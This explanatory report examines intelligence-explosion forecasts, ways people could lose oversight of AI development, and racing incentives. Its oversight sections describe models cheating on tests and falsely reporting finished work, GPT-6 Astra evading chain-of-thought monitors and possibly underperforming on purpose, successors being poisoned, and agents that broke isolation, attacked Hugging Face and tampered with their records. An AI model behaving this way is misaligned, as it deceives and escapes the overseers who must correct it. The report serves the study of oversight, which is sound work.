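Most of the literature describes this balance with a different number, the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β. In the long run, doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. Both *p* and *r* pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.3. They are easy to confuse because β is close to 1 in published averages, which makes *p* and *r* nearly equal.

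### The estimates of *r*

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compared the growth in that number with estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

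All three estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields start below 1, at 0.38 and 0.73, where the loop would fade.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so about 1.39 for both *p* and *r*. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Under full automation, each further doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. They assume that *r* stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

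The 17-month estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency triples each year, another common estimate, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold acceleration takes about 29. If *r* is 1.07, the bottom of the range for language models, and β is 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about seven years even with the original, faster doubling. The average λ is also above 1, although duplicated effort should keep it at 1 or below. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same *r* lengthens the 17 months to about 23. With the original inputs, the equation gives an infinite rate of progress after only 19 months, so it is a poor guide to anything beyond the tenfold acceleration.

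Ho and Whitfill treat their estimates with caution because counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, are a design feature of most language models and owe much to work on computer vision. They therefore tried a second measure, based on how fast OpenAI's computing power and staff grew from 2022 to 2025. Those growth rates imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this measure also misses outside work, since OpenAI draws on academic research. If research effort grew more slowly outside the companies than inside them, the true *r* is higher.

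Other errors could make estimates of *r* too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some gains that researchers attributed to better software may have depended on larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

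Ho and Whitfill also doubt the formula. Economists developed it for a world in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but the explosion would involve growth by orders of magnitude. The formula implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, but some experiments take weeks and some ideas depend on earlier ones. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI, but unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. A much smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, so the formula may understate what better AI would do.

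Even an accelerating loop eventually runs into physical limits. In the 17-month scenario, software becomes roughly 360 times as efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies such scenarios, assumes that once AI can fully automate AI research, efficiency can still grow by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion before reaching those limits. If this is even roughly right, there is enough room for a tenfold acceleration.

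### How long one turn of the loop takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a model before that model can help develop the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines what happens when each turn of the loop takes time. He calls the length of a turn the generation time.

For example, suppose *p* is 2, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 a year. In the continuous equation, *A* becomes infinite after one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, adding *A*² each time, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 after four years. *A* grows very fast, but it is finite at every date, and would be however large *p* was.

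Infinite growth by a fixed date therefore requires infinitely many turns before that date, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, at which point the singularity arrives. If the times shrank more slowly, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. The size of the improvements hardly matters, since even a fixed gain in each turn produces a singularity if the turns shorten quickly enough.

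Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. Solomonoff's first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but every later one takes a month, so the singularity disappears. Computers are still 32 times as fast after 46.5 months, and about 131,000 times as fast a year later. A minimum doubling time therefore prevents infinite speed but still allows an intelligence explosion in the sense that Chan and colleagues use.

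Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generations were getting shorter, continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off. On this view, rising growth rates would not be a sign of an approaching singularity. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and continued that way, it would never become infinite.

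The length of training runs is the most obvious lower limit. Large runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far this would hold back automated research. They say a company could get around the limit by training the same model further, or by using more efficient methods to bring a new model to a given level sooner.

Some loops are already much shorter, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around itself in seconds. However, Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. He suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, which the companies must already know.

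### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and AI experiments use a lot of computing power, or compute. If clever research can substitute for compute, a larger workforce can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. But if progress depends on having researchers and compute in fixed proportions, the extra researchers will have to wait for machines.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose between compute and labour from 2014 to 2024, as compute became far cheaper relative to wages. Their key measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is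 above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two models. In the first, which measures compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour can readily replace compute and an explosion needs only an *r* above 1. The second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all, and an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill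 and Wu find fairly implausible.

Both numbers are weak evidence. The study has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The second model therefore uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, and it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

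The ratio is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Ho and Whitfill's middle case, in which researchers can partly make up for missing compute, is unfavourable to an explosion. They guess from spending that compute accounts for two thirds of the research input. If the workforce grows and compute does not, this cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their 17-month calculation, so their result depends on research getting around the compute limit.

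There is some reason to think faster AI research could feed on itself. Researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave, and better researchers might make these predictions more reliably. More efficient software also lets each small experiment use less compute. But if only experiments near the scale of the largest models are informative, efficiency doesn't help, because the number of those experiments a company can run depends on how it divides its compute between experiments and training.

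A compute bottleneck could also allow a very large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case where compute and labour are mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days, at least until the remaining ideas became much harder to find.

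Software progress may also depend on growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have so far helped most at the largest scales. If better algorithms only help at ever larger scales, software progress will stall soon after compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to large-scale training because they expected the scale to keep increasing. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found different methods.

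The supply of compute can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening at individual companies, but they expect this loop to be slower than the software one. The world's AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months. The loop depends on permits and electricity as well as money, and in the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

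### Data and the tasks that resist automation

Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this shortage with reinforcement learning, because a program can check the model's own attempts. AI research suits this method, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the change helped. Biology suits it less well, because physical experiments are slower, noisier and more expensive.

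Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to improve algorithms from the broader ability to do economically valuable work. The feedback loop depends only on the first, so AI research could accelerate sharply while progress in medicine or management continued at its old pace. They consider this narrow explosion more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

Ord similarly points out that METR's time horizon would become infinite if a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even though the system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A narrow explosion would still matter a good deal for control, because people would have to keep up with AI research itself. It might also broaden if the automated researchers discovered how to build systems that learn other skills from very little data.

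Some parts of AI research may also resist automation, and by Amdahl's law those parts would limit the overall speedup. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, training as a whole becomes at most twice as efficient. Code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can likewise be sped up by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues add that partial automation could produce "growth spurts" that look like the start of an explosion.

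Chan and colleagues reply by citing a mathematical model by the researcher Tom Davidson and three economists. In the model, an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will prove hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

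At the end of November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that the intelligence explosion had no empirical support. El Louadi wrote that no AI system had kept improving itself without people, and that attempts to achieve this had levelled off after one or two rounds. People had devised every major advance of 2023 to 2025, and capabilities had risen smoothly with computing power, without sudden acceleration. Progress was also becoming more expensive. Annual spending on AI R&D rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

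Events in 2026 have made part of this outdated. METR's assessment of Anthropic found an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that beat human experts on a problem in AI safety, and an automated pipeline that produced a paper good enough to pass a workshop's peer review. But El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed a loop running without people, and Anthropic wrote in June, "We are not there yet."

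Some of the evidence against an intelligence explosion was weak from the start. El Louadi calculated his smooth curve of progress from the growth of training compute, not from measured results. In his formula, performance always rises smoothly with compute, so the curve could not have shown an acceleration. Scores on MMLU cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the yearly gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Sixty years without an explosion is also weak evidence, because until recently no machine could do enough AI research to start the loop.

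Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the loop is. They ask when AI would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software-driven explosion. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research is a version of *r* that counts compute as well as labour among the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
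- The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5, when they measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this estimate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
- The response of research to capabilities is the proportion by which one extra point on the index raises research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.

The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 per cent.

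Cunningham and colleagues think the real figure has been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. That works out to about 9 per cent per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is still too high. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

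The estimates of 9 per cent for the actual gain and 15 per cent for the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Their literature review includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold instead, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

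The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, but the condition depends on how much the latest point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect that amount to be rising, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. In the informal October polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed a twelvefold gain, while staff had reported a fourfold gain in March. If both figures are accurate, the rise exceeds 15 per cent per point unless the newer model scored at least eight points above Mythos Preview. But different people answered the two polls, and METR gives such answers little weight.

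Cunningham and colleagues show that economists could estimate the missing number from the share of a developer's research budget spent on running AI systems and from how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They found some data on the value of better models but none on the budget share. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, which companies already have in their accounts.

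## How people could lose oversight of AI development

People could lose oversight of AI development even without an intelligence explosion. Checking an AI system takes time and people who know what to look for, and a developer can run short of both when progress is fast.

### The argument from speed

The distance a car needs to stop includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before braking, however good the brakes are. Katja Grace and two co-authors make this comparison in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence. The argument has four premises:

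1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster changes leave people with less control, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

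AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace. New AI systems, or other technologies that AI invents, may also arrive much faster than comparable technologies did in the past, and society may change faster as a result. Control of AI development depends mostly on how fast new AI systems arrive. Automatic limits can restrain an agent that acts too quickly for people to follow, but they don't give people more time to understand the next model.

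It is hard to dispute that people need time to make good choices, but AI Impacts lists five objections to other parts of the argument. One is that AI may not speed up progress much more than other kinds of technology have. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that AI research is accelerating, but not that other fields are.

It is also unclear how much civilisation's survival has depended on people deliberately steering it. If it has mostly survived without that, losing control would matter less. This objection is stronger for society as a whole than for AI development, where a few people at each company do decide what to train and when to stop.

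Two more objections are that predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity requires strong evidence, and that the argument would justify worry about many technologies without giving us a way to tell which ones deserve it. Both count against the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence. They matter less for the narrower claim that developers could lose track of what they are building, because that claim doesn't require a catastrophe and most technologies don't take over the research that improves them.

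Finally, AI will probably help people detect and respond to dangers faster, as well as speeding up the dangers themselves. Chan and colleagues think that whether the responses keep pace depends on the field. Attack and defence in cybersecurity are both largely digital, so they might keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Oversight of AI research is mostly digital work, which strengthens the argument that it could keep pace, but it also needs human judgement, which AI doesn't speed up as easily.

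AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that rapid progress would leave people little time to learn from warnings. If very capable systems arrive soon after the first serious warning, researchers and governments will have barely begun to act on it.

### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a difference that changes over time:

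*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

*C*<sub>AI</sub> is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap between them, *G*, widens whenever capability grows faster than control.

A widening gap does not show that control has failed, because the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards are good enough as long as *G* stays below 10. They would still work if *G* grew from 2 to 6, and they would still be inadequate if *G* fell from 15 to 12. Nobody has established where the real threshold lies.

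Capability and control also have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the formula as shorthand. They warn that a single score for control could hide a serious weakness. For example, a developer's average score could rise because it greatly improved its protection against theft, even though it still couldn't tell when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

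They suggest judging oversight by whether it works in practice. A human reviewer's approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to assess it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome.

### A six-week safety review

Suppose a team needs six weeks for a safety review and can begin when a new generation of models is ready. If generations arrive every twelve weeks, the developer has six weeks after each review to fix what the team found. Large training runs can take three months or more, so this case is the closest to how developers now produce entirely new models.

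If a new generation arrives every six weeks, the team finishes reviewing each model just as the next one arrives. Development has doubled its pace and the review has not, so the gap between them has widened, but the team still checks every generation. It has no spare time, however, so if one review overruns by a week, every later review starts a week late unless the team makes up the time.

If a new generation of AI arrives every three weeks, a team that needs six weeks for each review can review only half of them. After 48 weeks, the team finishes its eighth review as the seventeenth generation arrives.

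A second review team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end six weeks after its model arrived. By then there would be two newer generations, which the model under review may have helped to build. If the reviewers found a serious fault, the developer would have to work out how far it had spread.

The developer could also wait for each model to pass review before using it to help build the next. If building a model takes three weeks and reviewing it takes six, a full cycle takes nine weeks instead of three. Oversight keeps up, but development is three times slower, and a company with close rivals may not accept that.

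Faster reviews would help too. If AI did four weeks of a six-week review ten times faster, the review would take 2.4 weeks and fit within the three-week cycle. Sienicki and Sienicki add that existing restrictions may already cover whatever changed in a new model. So when models change faster than people can respond, oversight fails only if the changes matter and the developer goes ahead anyway.

### Too much output to review

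Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and automated research has the same problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than people could check by running them again. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results. People could read these papers, but they relied on another AI system to check that the papers matched the code.

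People can check a sample of outputs instead of reading them all. If one output in a hundred has a certain fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the chance is only about 3 per cent. Sampling therefore finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones, and it works only if the reviewer recognises the fault.

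AI systems sometimes make faults harder to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These tasks invite cheating, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work.

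Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), expect training to make review even harder. If developers reward research that human judges approve of, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes that judges notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. The reasoning is plausible, but this is still a conjecture about how a research programme would fail, whereas there is already more output than people have time to review.

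### Losing skills and occasions to notice faults

Chan and colleagues suggest that as people do less AI research, they could lose both the expertise and the opportunities they need to find and fix problems, but they offer no measurements of this. One sign that such opportunities are becoming rarer is that fewer people attend OpenAI's office hours for researchers with broken experiments. That is probably good for productivity, but these meetings also let experienced staff see what was going wrong across many projects. We can't tell from attendance whether anyone's skills have declined.

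Companies will have reasons to leave people out of AI development. When Chen and colleagues gave AI agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction. A company that sees such results may stop asking its researchers for ideas, and the researchers would then get less practice at coming up with them.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a later stage in which researchers act like a funding body, setting broad priorities and judging the results that AI agents send back. In that role, they could reject a weak result but would be less likely to notice if something odd happened during an experiment.

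It seems easier to preserve people's research skills than their chances to notice faults. A company could have its staff do some research by hand for practice. But people often find faults while looking for something else, and a company can't easily schedule that.

### Relying on AI to check AI

Developers already use AI to monitor AI, and there is good evidence that it helps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger model o3-mini for cheating on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought. People could therefore use an older system that they understand fairly well to watch a newer one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

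In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect. OpenAI now uses it widely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated monitors watch all internal work in which Astra uses tools and alert people who can stop it.

AI systems that check each other's work may make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher's work passes through two checks, each of which misses 10 per cent of faults. If the checks fail independently, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10 per cent get past both, and the second check catches nothing new. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI checks to overlap more than human ones because AI systems often share training data, training methods and even a network. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, for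 example, Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A second AI system might catch this more readily than a person, so using AI as a checker has advantages as well as risks. People can still only guess how often AI systems that do research and AI systems that monitor them would miss the same serious fault.

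### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

The chain of thought helps oversight only if it shows what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this property might not survive changes in training or further scaling. Early in 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that its models were bad at controlling what they wrote in the chain of thought. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan.

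GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much better at it. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was also less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths when the monitor could see actions as well as reasoning.

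AISI tested two abilities that could help a model evade monitors, and OpenAI published the results in the system card:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| How often the model obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

The first figure may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Control over the reasoning also weakened as the reasoning grew longer. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

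OpenAI tested this, mostly by telling Astra to hide what it was doing. Astra could often avoid detection by monitors that saw only its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions did much better but were not perfect. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly trying to do badly on a test of its abilities. Undetected poor performance of this kind would undermine safety reviews, because reviewers use such tests to decide which precautions a model needs.

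Most of these results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it tends to do. One exception was a test in which Astra wrote down less of its reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it, although nobody had told it to hide anything.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs little written reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). He points out that a revolutionary can usefully write down train times in a notebook that the police will read, as long as the plot stays out of it. Similarly, a model might write out the harmless parts of a plan and leave out the rest.

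OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor. Astra may behave better, or the drop may be partly because its misconduct is harder to see. Its actions were visible too, so the improvement may well be real. But OpenAI says that readers should consider its alignment results alongside the limits of its monitoring.

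People also disagree about what caused the decline. OpenAI attributes it mainly to greater capability, but Mowshowitz thinks it is too large for that alone to explain. Some people suspected looped transformers, a design in which a network runs its calculations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more before writing anything. OpenAI says its limited use of this design had little effect. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

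If OpenAI is right about the cause, the problem may be harder to solve, because a company can abandon a design more easily than it can give up capability. OpenAI expects that if future generations show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that its present monitors could detect many kinds of misconduct. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a network's internal activity.

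### Passing faults to successors

Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. It could do this by writing flawed training data, rewarding the wrong behaviour or putting errors into the training code. This could happen without any intent to cause harm. For example, a model with a mistaken idea of honesty could pass that idea on to the next model.

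AI systems can already influence how more capable ones behave. In an early test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment-related training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, close to the released model's 72 per cent.

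Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples to do this. That is worrying because a flawed trainer might also need very few. But a person could read them all in 40 hours, at a minute per example. They might still miss a subtle fault.

Faults will not necessarily accumulate. Suppose each generation inherits a fraction *a* of its predecessor's faults and adds *b* new ones:

*F*<sub>next</sub> = *a* · *F* + *b*

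Suppose the first system has 10 faults (*F* = 10) and each new generation adds 10 more (*b* = 10). If oversight removes half of the inherited faults (*a* = 0.5), the number levels off at 20. If each inherited fault instead causes an average of 1.1 faults in the successor (*a* = 1.1), there are about 185 faults after ten generations. A developer can therefore tolerate some inherited faults, as long as it corrects faults faster than they multiply. Real faults differ in seriousness, so counting them is only a rough guide.

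Chen and colleagues cite research showing that one method for making a model more consistent can strengthen misaligned tendencies it already has. But that research concerns training within a single model, and the idea that a chain of AI developers could make each other steadily worse is still a conjecture.

### The incidents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated. Chan and colleagues also cite reports of three real-world incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, and of unsanctioned behaviour by agents during testing at AISI.

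These cases show that AI can affect outsiders while a developer is still testing it, so a safety review just before release comes too late to prevent this. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with the records of their work, so overseers can't assume that such records are complete.

However, the agents were attempting cybersecurity tests, not designing their successors, so the incidents are not examples of losing control of AI development. We also can't judge how common such behaviour is without knowing how many tests passed without trouble. According to OpenAI's system card, the company introduced stricter controls on training and evaluations after the attack, and it later required Astra models to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. So the incidents are evidence that oversight of internal research was inadequate, and that a company can still improve it after a failure.

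### Using AI to speed up safety work

If AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research, oversight need not fall behind. This is why Pachocki is counting on automated alignment researchers. The experiments that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026 are among the best evidence that such researchers could be useful.

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small AI model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

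The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across several tests, so they could not succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring the others. If a method achieves 80 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

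The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, which suggests that the methods changed the model's behaviour more generally. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the treated models nearly always behaved better than the originals.

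For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each method. The agents' best method beat the best human one in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while a researcher received $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. When test scores are noisy, the best of many attempts is partly due to luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. The result is still encouraging, because trying many ideas cheaply is one of the main advantages of automated research.

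Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and none of those methods became a reported result. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but some agents tried to mislead the reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

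The main limitation is that the agents worked on failures people already knew how to measure. Without a test for a new kind of failure, they would have had nothing to optimise. The tests are also only a rough guide to how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues think the hardest parts of alignment research involve deciding what a good test result implies about a much more capable model, and how much confidence to draw from many results that share the same assumptions. Human judgement on such questions can be badly wrong. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments eventually corrected them. A developer that wrongly concludes a powerful system is safe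 may release it before finding the mistake, so it can't rely on the same slow correction.

AI could therefore greatly speed up safety research, but capabilities could still advance faster. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. One of their agents had 48 hours, enough time for at most 96 half-hour training runs. If a fault appeared only after three days of work, the agent could not have tested any fix for it.

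## Why competition makes it hard to slow down

A developer that finishes each safety review before it builds the next model may fall behind rivals that don't wait. Developers can therefore end up racing even if they would all prefer a slower pace and none of them is reckless.

### Two developers and two sets of payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the usual case for racing as a game between two players. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) They mostly have countries in mind, but the game is the same for companies. Each player either holds back or races, and only the order of the payoffs matters:

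| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

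These payoffs leave out the danger that racers create for themselves. Suppose that losing control would hurt both developers, whoever caused it, and that the expected cost to each is 2 if one of them races and 3 if both do. Subtracting these costs gives a different game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

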